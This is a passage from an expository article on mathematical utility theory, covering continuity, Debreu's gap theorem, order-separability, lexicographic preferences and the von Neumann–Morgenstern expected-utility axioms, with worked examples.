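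So W contains the numbers from 0 up to but not including 2, and B contains 2 and everything above it. The ordering is monotone, and the two sets are nonempty and together cover every a. But because W is not closed, they can do so without overlapping, as they do here. The balanced bundles (2 − 1/n, 2 − 1/n) are all worse than (2, 1), while their limit (2, 2) is better. This limit reversal leaves (2, 1) without a balanced equivalent.

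Using the switching point as the utility would not represent these preferences. The switching point of (2, 1) is 2, but so is that of (2, 5), which beats (2, 2) and loses to every larger balanced bundle. Every bundle with 2 units of the first good would get utility 2, although the agent is not indifferent between any two of them.

### Eilenberg's and Debreu's theorems

Most sets of options have no diagonal. Samuel Eilenberg in 1941 and Gérard Debreu in 1954 and 1964 proved theorems that don't require one. These theorems use two conditions that limit how large and scattered the set of options can be.

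A topological space is separable if it has a countable subset that is dense, meaning that every non-empty open set contains at least one of its members. The plane is separable because every disc contains a point whose coordinates are both fractions.

A space is second countable if it has a countable family of open sets such that every open set is a union of members of the family. In the plane, the open discs whose radius and centre coordinates are rational form such a family. Second countability implies separability, since picking one option from each non-empty set in the family gives a countable dense subset. In a metric space the converse also holds, because the open balls of radius 1/n around the members of a countable dense subset, for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., form such a family.

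The two theorems, as stated by Bosi and Zuanon, in *Continuity and continuous multi-utility representations of nontotal preorders*, are:

- **Eilenberg's theorem:** every continuous preference ordering on a connected and separable topological space has a continuous utility function.
- **Debreu's theorem:** every continuous preference ordering on a second countable topological space has a continuous utility function.

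According to Khan and Uyanık, Eilenberg's own version also required that no two different options tie, and Debreu dropped this requirement in 1954. The change was essential for consumer theory because every continuous ordering of the plane has ties. If a continuous ordering had no ties, removing a point that is neither best nor worst would split the remaining points into two non-empty open sets, those better than it and those worse. This is impossible because the plane with one point removed is still connected.

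Khan and Uyanık also argue that Debreu's version for connected spaces assumes more than it needs to. Their extension of Schmeidler's theorem derives completeness and full transitivity from weaker assumptions, provided the agent has at least one strict preference.

Wold's bundles form a connected, second countable space, so either theorem applies to them, even without monotonicity. They therefore also cover the agent with the ideal bundle (3, 5).

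Neither theorem covers every case the other does. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, the space is second countable but not connected, so only Debreu's theorem applies. Only Eilenberg's theorem applies to the set of all functions from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, with convergence checked at each point separately. This space is connected and separable but not second countable. It is separable because every non-empty open set contains all the functions whose values at some finite set of points are close enough to given values. We can always find such a function by joining finitely many dots with rational coordinates, and there are only countably many functions of this kind. To see that the space is not second countable, note that for each point t, the functions with f(t) > 1/2 form an open set. A countable base would need a non-empty member inside each of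 these sets, but any non-empty open set fits inside only finitely many of them, and there are uncountably many values of t.

A continuous ordering on a separable space may have no utility function. Let the options be pairs (t, k), where t is any real number and k is 0 or 1, ranked lexicographically. The order topology is the smallest topology that makes the strict contour sets open, so the ordering is continuous in it. The pairs with rational t form a countable dense subset, so the space is separable. A utility function u would give an interval from u(t, 0) to u(t, 1) for every real t. These intervals would not overlap, and each would contain a rational number, so there could be only countably many of them. Since there are uncountably many real numbers, no utility function exists.

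This is essentially the only way that separability can fail to guarantee a utility function. Wakker (1988) proves in *Continuity of Preference Relations for Separable Topologies* that an ordering is continuous under some separable topology exactly when some map from its options to pairs (t, k) of this kind preserves the ranking. With a suitably chosen map, the ordering has a utility function exactly when only countably many values of t appear with k = 1.

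A separable metric space is second countable, so Debreu's theorem covers it. If a metric space is not separable, some continuous ordering on it has no utility function. *Topologies for the Continuous Representability of All Continuous Total Preorders* attributes this result to Estévez and Hervés.

### First stage: a utility function from a countable set

The proof first builds a utility function, which may be discontinuous, and then makes it continuous. The first stage requires a countable set of options that distinguishes every strictly ranked pair. The difficulty comes from jumps, which are pairs x ≻ y with no option ranked strictly between them.

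A continuous ordering on a connected space has no jumps, meaning no pair x ≻ y without an option strictly between them. Suppose there were such a pair. The options better than y form an open set containing x, and the options worse than x form an open set containing y. By completeness and transitivity, every option is in at least one of these sets. No option is in both, because it would lie strictly between x and y. The space would then be the union of two disjoint, nonempty open sets, which contradicts connectedness.

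So if x ≻ y, the set of options strictly between them is non-empty, and it is open because it is the intersection of two open sets. A countable dense subset therefore has a member between x and y. Let u(x) be the total weight of the subset's members that are strictly worse than x, with weights assigned as in the construction for countably many options. The member between x and y then counts toward u(x) but not u(y). If x ∼ y, the sums are equal, so u is a utility function in Eilenberg's case.

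In Debreu's case there may be jumps, but second countability ensures that there are at most countably many. If x ≻ y is a jump, the options worse than x form an open set, and y is a best member of it. Some set in the countable family contains y and lies inside this open set, so y is a best member of that set too. The best options in any one set tie with each other, so each set in the family corresponds to at most one jump, counting tied options as the same.

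We can now add the lower end of each jump to the countable dense subset and assign weights as before. If x ≻ y is a jump, the weight of y (or of an option tied with it) counts toward u(x) but not u(y). For any other pair x ≻ y, some member of the dense subset lies strictly between x and y. So the enlarged set has a member ranked weakly between the options in any strictly ranked pair, which means the ordering is order-separable.

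The same reasoning works for a separable space made up of countably many connected pieces. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) covers this case. Each connected piece must lie entirely on one side of a jump, since otherwise the jump would split it. The upper ends of different jumps therefore lie in different pieces, so there are no more jumps than pieces.

### Second stage: gaps in the range

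The utility function from the first stage may be discontinuous even when the ordering is continuous. For example, suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 2, with larger numbers better. The function u(x) = x for x up to 1 and u(x) = x + 1 for x above 1 represents this ordering, but it is discontinuous at 1. The options 1 + 1/n converge to 1, and their utilities 2 + 1/n converge to 2, but u(1) = 1.

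The utilities that occur are the numbers in [0, 1] and (2, 3], which leaves a gap at (1, 2]. The function g closes this gap, where g(s) = s for utilities up to 1 and g(s) = s − 1 for utilities above 2. Since g is strictly increasing on the utilities that occur, v(x) = g(u(x)) is still a utility function, and it equals x, which is continuous.

Debreu calls such a missing interval a gap. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (Ouwehand, 2010) quotes his definition, in which a gap is an interval of more than one point that contains no utilities, has utilities both below and above it, and is as long as possible. A gap is open if both endpoints are utilities, closed if neither is, and half-open if exactly one is.

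| Options, larger is better | Utility function | Gap | Is it continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | x up to 1, x + 1 above 1 | Half-open: includes 2 but not 1 | No |
| 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 | x | Open: strictly between 1 and 2 | Yes |
| 0 to 2, leaving out 1 | x below 1, x + 1 above 1 | Closed: includes both 1 and 2 | Yes |

The second gap comes from a jump between options 1 and 2. No relabelling can close it, because the two options need different utilities, but the utility function is still continuous there because the options are not close together. In the third case, the options approach 1 from both sides but 1 itself is missing, so there is no limit option at which the function could be discontinuous. When the ordering is continuous, only half-open gaps can make a utility function discontinuous.

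Debreu's gap theorem says that for any set S of real numbers, there is a strictly increasing function g from S to the real numbers such that all the gaps in g(S) are open. Let S be the set of utilities from the first stage and let v(x) = g(u(x)). To show that v is continuous, we need to show that for every number c the options with v(x) > c form an open set, and so do the options with v(x) < c. By symmetry it is enough to check the first:

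- If c is the utility of some option y, these are the options better than y, which form an open set because the ordering is continuous.
- If c lies in a gap, the lower endpoint of the gap is the utility of some option y, because the gap is open. No utilities lie between that endpoint and c, so these are again the options better than y.
- If c is neither a utility nor in a gap, but has utilities on both sides, then there are utilities above c that are arbitrarily close to it. The set is the union of the sets of options better than y, for all y with v(y) > c, and a union of open sets is open.
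- If all utilities are above c, or all are below it, the set contains every option or none.

A continuous ordering that has a utility function therefore also has a continuous one. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, describes this step as most of the work in Debreu's 1964 paper. Debreu's result uses the order topology, so it covers every ordering with a utility function. For example, the ordering of guesses in *The Price Is Right* has no continuous utility function under ordinary distance, but it has one in its own order topology, where guesses just above $700 are not close to $700.

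### Why shifting the pieces together doesn't always work

If the range has finitely many half-open gaps, we can slide its pieces together as in the example, but with infinitely many gaps the result may no longer be a utility function for these preferences.

An example is the earlier utility function for the numbers from 0 to 1, in which u(x) is the total weight of the fractions strictly below x. Suppose that only the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 have weights, and that these add up to 1. Each such fraction q creates a half-open gap just above u(q), with length equal to the weight of q. The utilities run from 0 to 1, and the gaps also have a total length of 1. Closing them all by sliding lowers u(x) by the total length of the gaps below it, which is the total weight of the fractions below x. That total is u(x) itself, so every option ends up with utility 0.

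So the proof has to assign new numbers that depend only on the order of the old ones, ignoring the distances between them. Ouwehand does this with a procedure that textbooks already use for countable sets. First choose a countable subset Z of S that contains both ends of every jump in S, the least member of S if there is one, and at least one member of S from every open interval that contains any. List the members of Z and give each a number f(z) between 0 and 1:

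1. The first member gets 1/2.
2. A new member that falls between earlier ones gets the midpoint of the numbers of its two nearest neighbours among them.
3. A new member above all earlier ones gets the midpoint between the highest number so far and 1. One below all earlier ones gets half the lowest number so far.

In the one-gap example, S contains the numbers from 0 to 1 and those above 2 up to 3. Suppose the list begins 0, 1, 3, 5/2, 9/4. Then f(0) = 1/2, f(1) = 3/4, f(3) = 7/8, f(5/2) = 13/16 and f(9/4) = 25/32. The closest value above f(1) is first 1/8 away, then 1/16, then 1/32. The distance halves again whenever the list reaches a member of S between 1 and the lowest member above 1 listed so far. The gap therefore closes without any deliberate shift. If 2 were also in S, no member would lie between 1 and 2, so the halving would stop once both were on the list, and an open gap would remain.

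To prove this in general, cut Z into two non-empty parts, with every member of the lower part A below every member of the upper part B. If A has no greatest member or B has no least, there can be no space between the numbers f gives to A and those it gives to B. Let p be the least upper bound of A's numbers and q the greatest lower bound of B's. Suppose, for contradiction, that q exceeds p by some positive amount d.

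Some initial part of the list includes a member of A with a number above p − d and a member of B with a number below q + d. Let a be the highest member of A in that part, and b the lowest member of B. Since A has no greatest member or B has no least, some later member of Z lies strictly between a and b. The first one to appear gets the midpoint (f(a) + f(b))/2, which is greater than (p − d + q)/2 = p and less than (p + q + d)/2 = q. This is a contradiction, because no member of A has a number above p and no member of B has one below q.

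For each s in S, let g(s) be the least upper bound of f(z) over all z in Z with z ≤ s. This g agrees with f on Z and is strictly increasing. Any gap in the range of g divides Z into a lower and an upper part, with a gap between the values of f on the two parts. By the argument above, the lower part has a greatest member and the upper part has a least member. The values of f at these two members are the endpoints of the gap in the range of g, so that gap is open.

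### The error of 1954 and its repair

Ouwehand reports that Debreu found an error in his original 1954 proof ten years later and corrected it by proving the gap theorem. Ouwehand does not identify the faulty step, but the gap theorem is used to turn a utility function into a continuous one, which suggests that the error was in that step and not in the construction of the first utility function. Debreu's 1954 theorem was still true, and the 1964 paper gave a valid proof.

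That proof of the gap theorem took four pages, and Ouwehand calls it long and complicated, which is why some standard textbooks left it out. Others looked for shorter proofs. Bowen published a one-page proof of the utility theorem in 1968, and Jaffray an elementary one in 1975. In *Debreu's Gap Theorem* (1992), Beardon gave a new proof of the gap theorem itself, and Bosi and Mehta published another elementary approach in 2002. Ouwehand's proof resembles Jaffray's, though he found it independently.

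Other proofs avoid the gap theorem. Varma proves continuity using only the order structure of the real numbers, without distances or arithmetic. Mehta (1986), in *Existence of an Order-Preserving Function on Normally Preordered Spaces*, starts from Urysohn's theorem that, in a large class of spaces, for any two closed sets with no member in common, some continuous function is 0 on one and 1 on the other. Leopoldo Nachbin extended this to functions that also respect an ordering. If countably many such functions together distinguish every strictly ranked pair, their sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is a continuous utility function.

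The gap theorem becomes harder when the size of utility differences matters. In a semiorder, the agent notices a difference only when it exceeds a fixed threshold, like a coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar. If the threshold is 1, the agent prefers y to x exactly when u(x) + 1 < u(y). Closing a half-open gap by rearranging the utilities could then bring two options within 1 of each other and erase a preference. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, proves that for bounded semiorders we can remove the half-open gaps while keeping the threshold.

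## Which preference orderings have a utility function

Continuity isn't necessary for a preference ordering to have a utility function, and on some sets of options it isn't sufficient, although people often describe it as the condition an ordering must meet. The ordering of guesses in *The Price Is Right* is discontinuous and has a utility function, while the lexicographic ordering of pairs (t, k), with k equal to 0 or 1, is continuous in its order topology and has none. Some textbooks give conditions that are too weak. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises the finance theorists Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity are enough when the options are bundles of goods.

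An ordering is representable if it has a utility function, continuous or not. An ordering is representable if and only if it is order-separable, a condition that does not involve limits or distances.

### Order-separability

A preference ordering has a utility function exactly when it is order-separable, meaning that there is a countable set Z of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. This z can tie with x or y, or be one of them.

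Every ordering of countably many options is order-separable, because Z can contain all of them. If the options are the real numbers and larger is better, Z can be the set of fractions. If we instead rank each real number by its integer part, the largest whole number that does not exceed it, then 1.2 ties with 1.9, and both are worse than 2. Z can then be the set of whole numbers, since every real number ties with its integer part.

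The condition came from the mathematical study of ordered sets. Varma writes that the modern proof of the existence of a utility function rests on a theorem by Georg Cantor. In 1948 Garrett Birkhoff gave a criterion for when an ordering without ties fits inside the real line. *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I* (2013) points out that Debreu's necessary and sufficient condition for a utility function is Birkhoff's criterion applied to groups of tied options.

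These names now belong to slightly different conditions. Herden and Pallack (2000), in *Useful topologies and separable systems*, define four, each of which requires a countable set Z:

- **Cantor-separability:** whenever x ≻ y, some member of Z lies strictly between them.
- **Birkhoff-separability:** the same, but only for pairs in which neither x nor y belongs to Z.
- **Debreu-separability:** whenever x ≻ y, some member of Z lies weakly between them. This is order-separability.
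- **Jaffray-separability:** whenever x ≻ y, Z has members z and z′ with x ≽ z ≻ z′ ≽ y.

Cantor's condition is too strong, because the whole numbers have a utility function even though no whole number lies strictly between 1 and 2. Jaffray's condition is equivalent to Debreu's, and so is Birkhoff's when there are no ties. Birkhoff's is not equivalent in general, a point Herden and Pallack credit to Mehta. The ranking by integer part is a counterexample. It has a utility function, the integer part itself. But any countable Z leaves out some number between 0 and 1 and some number between 1 and 2, and no option ranks strictly between those two, so the ranking is not Birkhoff-separable.

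### Both directions of the proof

Suppose Z is a countable set of the required kind. Give its members positive weights with a finite total, as in the earlier construction for countably many options. Define u(x) as twice the total weight of the members worse than x, plus the total weight of the members that tie with x.

If x ∼ y, then u(x) = u(y). If x ≻ y, every member of Z counts at least as much toward u(x) as toward u(y), so we only need to find one that counts more. Take z in Z with x ≽ z ≽ y. If z is worse than x, it counts twice toward u(x) and at most once toward u(y). If z ties with x, it counts once toward u(x) and not at all toward u(y), because z ≻ y. In both cases u(x) > u(y).

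Members of Z that tie with an option must also add to its utility. If the only options are 1 and 0, with 1 better, then Z could contain only 1. Neither option is better than 1, so if only worse members of Z counted, both options would get utility 0.

For the other direction, suppose that u is a utility function. We can build Z in two steps.

1. For each pair of fractions p < q, if any option has a utility strictly between p and q, put one such option in Z. There are only countably many pairs of fractions, so this adds only countably many options.
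2. For each jump x ≻ y, meaning a pair with no option strictly between, put x in Z. If several jumps differ only by ties, one of them is enough.

The second step also adds only countably many options, because the intervals from u(y) to u(x) for different jumps don't overlap, each contains a fraction, and there are only countably many fractions.

Take any x ≻ y. If the pair is a jump, Z contains x or an option that ties with x. Otherwise, some option w lies strictly between x and y. Choose a fraction p between u(y) and u(w), and a fraction q between u(w) and u(x). The member of Z that we chose for p and q has a utility between u(y) and u(x), so it ranks between y and x.

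### The lexicographic ordering of the plane

The lexicographic ordering of the plane is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, trace this result back at least to Debreu in 1954.

Suppose there were a utility function u. As in the earlier argument for pairs (t, k), every real number r would need its own interval, from u(r, 0) to u(r, 1). These intervals can't overlap, because (s, 0) ≻ (r, 1) whenever s > r. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many reals and only countably many rationals.

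Shi and colleagues use a related argument. They fix the second coordinate at 0 and define g(r) = u(r, 0), which increases with r. For every s greater than r, however close, g(s) is greater than u(r, 1), which is greater than g(r). So g would have to jump at every real number, which is impossible because an increasing function can jump at only countably many points.

The ordering is not order-separable. Only points with first coordinate r rank weakly between (r, 0) and (r, 1), so Z would need a different member for each real number r and could not be countable.

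The proof uses only two values of the second coordinate, so even a yes-or-no tie-breaker rules out a utility function when the main criterion varies over a continuum. The problem can arise even with a single good, a possibility Varma also notes. There are as many points in the plane as there are real numbers, so we can pair them one to one and rank the numbers as the lexicographic ordering ranks the corresponding points. The resulting ordering of quantities of the good has no utility function.

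### The four combinations

An ordering passes the limit-reversal test if it has no limit reversals. Some orderings that pass have a utility function and some don't, and the same is true of orderings that fail.

| Ordering | Which sequences converge | Limit-reversal test | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundles, by the product x₁x₂ | The usual ones | Passes | x₁x₂ |
| Real numbers, by integer part | The usual ones | Fails | The integer part |
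| Pairs of rationals, lexicographic | The usual ones | Fails | Total weight of the worse pairs |
| Points of the plane, lexicographic | The usual ones | Fails | None |
| Points of the plane, lexicographic | Only eventually constant ones | Passes | None |

The ranking by integer part is discontinuous because the numbers 1 − 1/n all tie with 0, while their limit, 1, is better than 0. Every utility function for it therefore jumps at 1. A jump in just one utility function wouldn't show that the preferences are discontinuous, since a continuous ordering can also have utility functions with jumps. The ordering on pairs of rationals is discontinuous as well, because the points used for the limit reversal in the plane, (1/n, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), all have rational coordinates. But it has a utility function because there are only countably many such pairs.

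Suppose we define convergence on the plane so that a sequence converges only if it is eventually constant. The lexicographic ordering is then continuous, but it still has no utility function, because the proof above doesn't use distance.

An ordering has a utility function exactly when it is continuous in some second countable topology. Herden and Pallack list second countability of the order topology as another condition equivalent to having a utility function. Every ordering is continuous in its own order topology, so an ordering with a utility function is continuous in a second countable topology. Conversely, by Debreu's theorem, every continuous ordering on a second countable space has a utility function.

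For the ranking by integer part, each block of numbers from an integer k up to but not including k + 1 is open in the order topology. The block that contains 1 includes none of the numbers 1 − 1/n, so they no longer converge to 1 and the limit reversal disappears.

### Less artificial continuous orderings with no utility function

A notion of convergence that excludes almost every sequence is artificial. But some continuous orderings have no utility function even when many sequences converge.

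The ordering of pairs (t, k) is one of them. Here t could be the amount of milk in a bottle, with k equal to 1 if the bottle has a lid and 0 if it doesn't. The agent prefers more milk to less and, between equal amounts, prefers a bottle with a lid. In the order topology, bottles containing t − 1/n converge to (t, 0) and bottles containing t + 1/n converge to (t, 1), whether or not they have lids.

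Under ordinary distance, which treats the lid as a separate coordinate, the ordering has the same kind of limit reversal as the plane.

Wakker shows that the order topology here is separable with two levels of the tie-breaker but not with more. With three levels, 0, 1 and 2, the option (t, 1) is the only one strictly between (t, 0) and (t, 2), so it forms an open set by itself. A dense set must therefore contain (t, 1) for every real number t, so it cannot be countable.

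Estevez Toranzo and Hervés-Beloso (1995), in *On the existence of continuous preference orderings without utility representations*, proved that every non-separable metric space has a continuous preference ordering with no utility function. Together with Debreu's theorem, which covers separable metric spaces, this means that all continuous preference orderings on a metric space have a utility function if and only if the space is separable.

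Non-separable spaces arise in economics when there are infinitely many goods or dates. Consider endless streams of yearly payments between 0 and 1, and let the distance between two streams be the smallest number that none of their yearly differences exceeds. There are uncountably many streams made up only of 0s and 1s, and any two of them are at distance 1. No stream is therefore within 1/3 of two of them, so no countable set is dense. This space is connected, so connectedness and continuity together don't guarantee a utility function.

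The choice of distance matters here too. For non-negative payment streams with a finite total, let the distance between two streams be the sum of the absolute differences between their yearly payments. The streams with finitely many nonzero payments, all rational, then form a countable dense set, so the space is separable and every continuous ordering on it has a utility function.

In *On Non Representable Preferences*, Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993) prove the theorem by constructing the ordering. They use the countable ordinals, which are labels that begin 0, 1, 2, … and continue with a new label after every infinite sequence. There are uncountably many of these labels, but each has only countably many below it, so any countable collection of them has another label above it.

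1. In a non-separable metric space, there is a distance ε > 0 and an uncountable set of options that are all at least 3ε apart. Assign a different option from this set to each label.
2. Insert a copy of the numbers between 0 and 1 between each label and the next. The result is called the long line. The stretch from 0 up to any later label has the same order structure as the ordinary interval from 0 to 1.
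3. Draw a ball of radius ε around each labelled option. Give every option outside the balls position 0 on the long line. Inside a ball, let the position rise continuously from 0 at the edge to the ball's label at the centre.
4. Rank options by their positions.

The ordering is continuous because positions change continuously inside each ball and fall to 0 at its edge, and the balls are well apart. Suppose it had a utility function. Then we could pick a countable list of options whose utilities reach or approach the least upper bound of all utilities, or grow without limit if there is no bound. Some label lies above the positions of all the options on the list, so the option at the centre of that label's ball is better than all of them. If the utilities are bounded, this centre's utility must be at least the least upper bound. But the centre with the next label is better still, so its utility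 would exceed the bound, which is impossible. If the utilities on the list grow without limit, the first centre already gives a contradiction, because no number exceeds them all.

Separability is not always necessary for spaces without a distance. Arias de Reyna and colleagues cite a theorem by Monteiro for spaces in which a continuous path joins any two options. On such a space, a continuous ordering has a utility function exactly when some countable set contains, for every option, a member at least as good and a member at least as bad. A best and a worst option together form such a set, and every continuous ordering on a compact space has both. Some compact spaces with such paths are not separable.

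### When lexicographic orderings have a utility function

Suppose a traveller ranks hotel rooms by a whole number of stars, s, and uses floor area, a, only to break ties. Then s + a/(1 + a) is a utility function. The second term increases with area but never reaches 1, so extra area can't make up for a missing star. A three-star room has utility 3.5 if its area is 1 and 3.9 if its area is 9, while a four-star room has utility at least 4. If the traveller puts area first and uses stars to break ties, no utility function exists, because each of uncountably many areas would need its own interval of utility values, and the real line contains only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

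Shi and colleagues prove the general result for lexicographic orderings of attributes that each have a utility function and at least two levels. If no two levels of any attribute tie, the ordering has a utility function exactly when every attribute except possibly the last has countably many levels. For example, an ordering that compares a rational number first and a real number second has a utility function, but it doesn't if the real number comes first.

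When the first attribute can be any rational number, we can't give each level an interval of length 1 as we did for stars, because there are infinitely many rationals between any two. We instead list the rationals and give them positive weights with a finite total. The interval for a rational number starts at the total weight of all smaller rationals, and its length is that number's weight. An increasing function of the second attribute, y, with values between 0 and 1, such as eʸ/(1 + eʸ), then gives the position within the interval as a fraction of its length.

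If an agent ranks pairs of real numbers by the integer part of the first number and then by the second number, the ordering has a utility function. First numbers with the same integer part count as one level, so the first criterion distinguishes only countably many levels.

There can also be infinitely many attributes, one for each whole number, if each has countably many levels. No attribute can then have uncountably many levels, because that exception applies only to the last attribute and there is no last one. For example, suppose infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are ranked by the first position where they differ, with 1 preferred to 0. Adding 1/3ⁱ for each 1 in position i gives a utility function, because a 1 in any position is worth twice as much as 1s in all later positions combined. Using 1/2ⁱ instead would fail, because 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … would both get 1/2. With 1/3ⁱ,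 they get 1/3 and 1/6.

Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which about two-thirds of the subjects used a lexicographic rule to evaluate smartphones. These subjects' preferences still have a utility function, because every ordering of a finite set of smartphones has one.

*A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) distinguishes two continuity conditions for preferences over mixtures of divisible and indivisible goods. Conditional continuity requires closed upper and lower contour sets only among options with the same quantities of the indivisible goods. Unconditional continuity extends this requirement to options with different quantities of those goods.

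Suppose an agent ranks bundles by litres of milk and breaks ties by the number of eggs. Among bundles with the same number of eggs, the agent ranks by milk alone, so conditional continuity holds. But the limit reversal from the plane involves bundles with different numbers of eggs, so unconditional continuity fails. The ordering also has no utility function. Blackorby and colleagues prove that unconditional continuity guarantees a utility function when the divisible quantities form a connected set. For these bundles, unconditional continuity is equivalent to ordinary continuity, since a convergent sequence of whole numbers is eventually constant. They also note that some orderings that satisfy only conditional continuity still have a utility function, though it must be discontinuous in the divisible goods.

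### Utility as a vector

Another response to the lexicographic ordering is to let utility be a vector of real numbers instead of a single number. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that every preference ordering has a utility function of this kind, with the vectors ranked lexicographically. The vectors may be infinitely long. For the lexicographic ordering of the plane, each point's vector is its pair of coordinates.

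*Continuous Multi-Utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024) gives a construction that uses only 0s and 1s. Options that tie form a group. Given a list of the groups, each option gets a 1 for every group it is at least as good as and a 0 for every other group. If the list, from best to worst, is curry, then pizza and pasta, then salad, curry gets (1, 1, 1), pizza and pasta get (0, 1, 1), and salad gets (0, 0, 1). If x ≻ y, then x has a 1 wherever y does and at least one more, so x has the 1 at the first position where they differ. If there are too many groups for an ordinary list, the positions can continue past the whole numbers, as the countable ordinals do.

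According to the same paper, Chipman argued that utility is by nature a lexicographic vector and that such a vector is easier to understand than a real number. He also objected that a real-valued utility function requires a countable set like Z, and that countability has no intuitive economic appeal. This is a fair objection to treating order-separability as a principle of rational choice, because wanting more milk, and a lid when the amounts are equal, doesn't seem to depend on whether a set is countable.

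Some vectors also have a natural interpretation. Knoblauch imagines a team of executives, each with a utility function. The top executive chooses between two alternatives unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the choice to the next in line, and so on. The executives' utilities, in order of seniority, form a vector that represents the team's preferences lexicographically. The team's preferences may have no real-valued utility function, even though each executive's preferences have one.

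But the general theorem doesn't guarantee a short vector or one with meaningful components. The construction from 0s and 1s requires the whole ranking before it can assign even one vector, and it uses as many components as there are groups of tied options. Wakker notes that Chipman found natural cases in which even the shortest possible vector has uncountable length, and Varma also warns that countably many components may not be enough.

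The ordering built from the long line shows why. Suppose a vector with real components numbered 1, 2, 3, …, compared lexicographically, represented it. As the labels increase, the first component at the centres of the balls can never fall. If it kept rising, there would be uncountably many non-overlapping intervals between its values, which is impossible on the real line, so it must be constant from some label on. After that, the same argument applies to the second component, then the third, and so on. Some label lies above all the labels at which these components become constant. Beyond it, two centres with different labels would have the same vector, although one is strictly better.

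Using several utility functions without ranking them by priority doesn't help either. In a multi-utility representation, x ≽ y exactly when every function in a family gives x at least as high a value as y. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) states that a complete ordering that is not order-separable has no such representation with countably many functions. If it had one, we could rescale the functions to lie between 0 and 1 and add them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Whenever x ≻ y, every function would be at least as high at x as at y, and at least one would be higher, so the sum would be an ordinary utility function.

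## Continuity over lotteries and expected utility

We can mix any two lotteries, which we can't do with most options. If P and R are lotteries and p is a number from 0 to 1, the mixture pP + (1 − p)R gives each outcome p times its probability under P plus 1 − p times its probability under R. This is like flipping a biased coin to decide whether the agent plays P or R. Mixtures let us state continuity without first choosing a distance between lotteries.

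### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves a version for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. It has four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, and the others are:

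- Independence: for any lotteries P, Q and R and any p above 0 and up to 1, P ≽ Q exactly when pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R.
- The Archimedean axiom: if P ≻ Q ≻ R, then some mixture of P and R with both probabilities positive is better than Q, and another is worse than Q.

A preference ordering satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries P and Q, P ≽ Q exactly when the expected utility of P is at least that of Q. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

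Independence lets an agent use easy comparisons to settle hard ones. Fishburn imagines someone who prefers an 80% chance of $100 to a sure $50, but can't decide between two other lotteries. The first pays $50 with probability 10%, $80 with probability 45% and $100 with probability 45%. The second pays nothing with probability 2%, $80 with probability 45% and $100 with probability 53%. Both give a 90% chance of playing the same fifty-fifty lottery between $80 and $100. The remaining 10% chance yields a sure $50 in the first lottery and the 80% chance of $100 in the second, so by independence the second is better.

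People often violate independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $500,000 to a lottery that pays $2.5 million with probability 10%, $500,000 with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The options in the first choice share an 89% chance of $500,000, and those in the second share an 89% chance of nothing. Without the shared part, each choice is between a sure $500,000 and a 10/11 chance of $2.5 million, so independence requires people to choose the same way in both.

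### How the axiom builds the utility scale

Suppose an agent prefers curry to pizza and pizza to salad. Give curry utility 1 and salad utility 0. By independence, raising the chance of curry in a lottery between curry and salad always improves it. Let p* be the greatest lower bound of the chances of curry at which this lottery is better than pizza. At p* itself, the agent must be indifferent between the lottery and pizza:

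- If the lottery at p* were better than pizza, the Archimedean axiom would give a mixture of it with salad that is still better than pizza. But this mixture has a chance of curry below p*.
- If it were worse than pizza, the axiom would give a mixture of it with curry that is still worse. But this mixture has a chance of curry above p*, and all such lotteries are better than pizza.

Suppose p* is 0.7, so the agent is indifferent between pizza and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of curry and a 0.3 chance of salad. Pizza then gets utility 0.7.

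We can now rank a second lottery, which gives curry with probability 0.3, pizza with probability 0.5 and salad with probability 0.2. By independence, replacing pizza with its equivalent lottery leaves the agent indifferent. The total chance of curry becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Since 0.65 is less than 0.7, the agent prefers getting pizza for certain to playing this lottery.

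The proof in Denti's lecture notes *Expected Utility* (2015) follows the same steps. It resembles Wold's construction for bundles of goods, but uses lotteries between the best and worst alternatives instead of the balanced bundles on the diagonal.

If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one, but the utility scale still extends beyond 0 and 1. Suppose salad has utility 0 and curry has utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between curry and a 0.25 chance of a banquet with salad otherwise. Then 0.25 times the banquet's utility must equal 1, so the banquet has utility 4. Similarly, if the agent is indifferent between salad and a 0.2 chance of curry with burnt toast otherwise, burnt toast has utility −0.25.

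The choice of 0 for salad and 1 for curry was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does not change how expected utility ranks the lotteries, but other changes can. For example, squaring 1, 0.7 and 0 gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which preserves the ranking of the three dinners. But a lottery with a 0.6 chance of curry and a 0.4 chance of salad would now have expected utility 0.6 and rank above pizza, although the agent prefers pizza. Ratios of utility differences therefore have meaning here, unlike in the ordinal case. They describe the risks the agent would accept and need not measure pleasure.

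### Four continuity conditions

The Archimedean axiom is one of several continuity conditions for lotteries. The others are:

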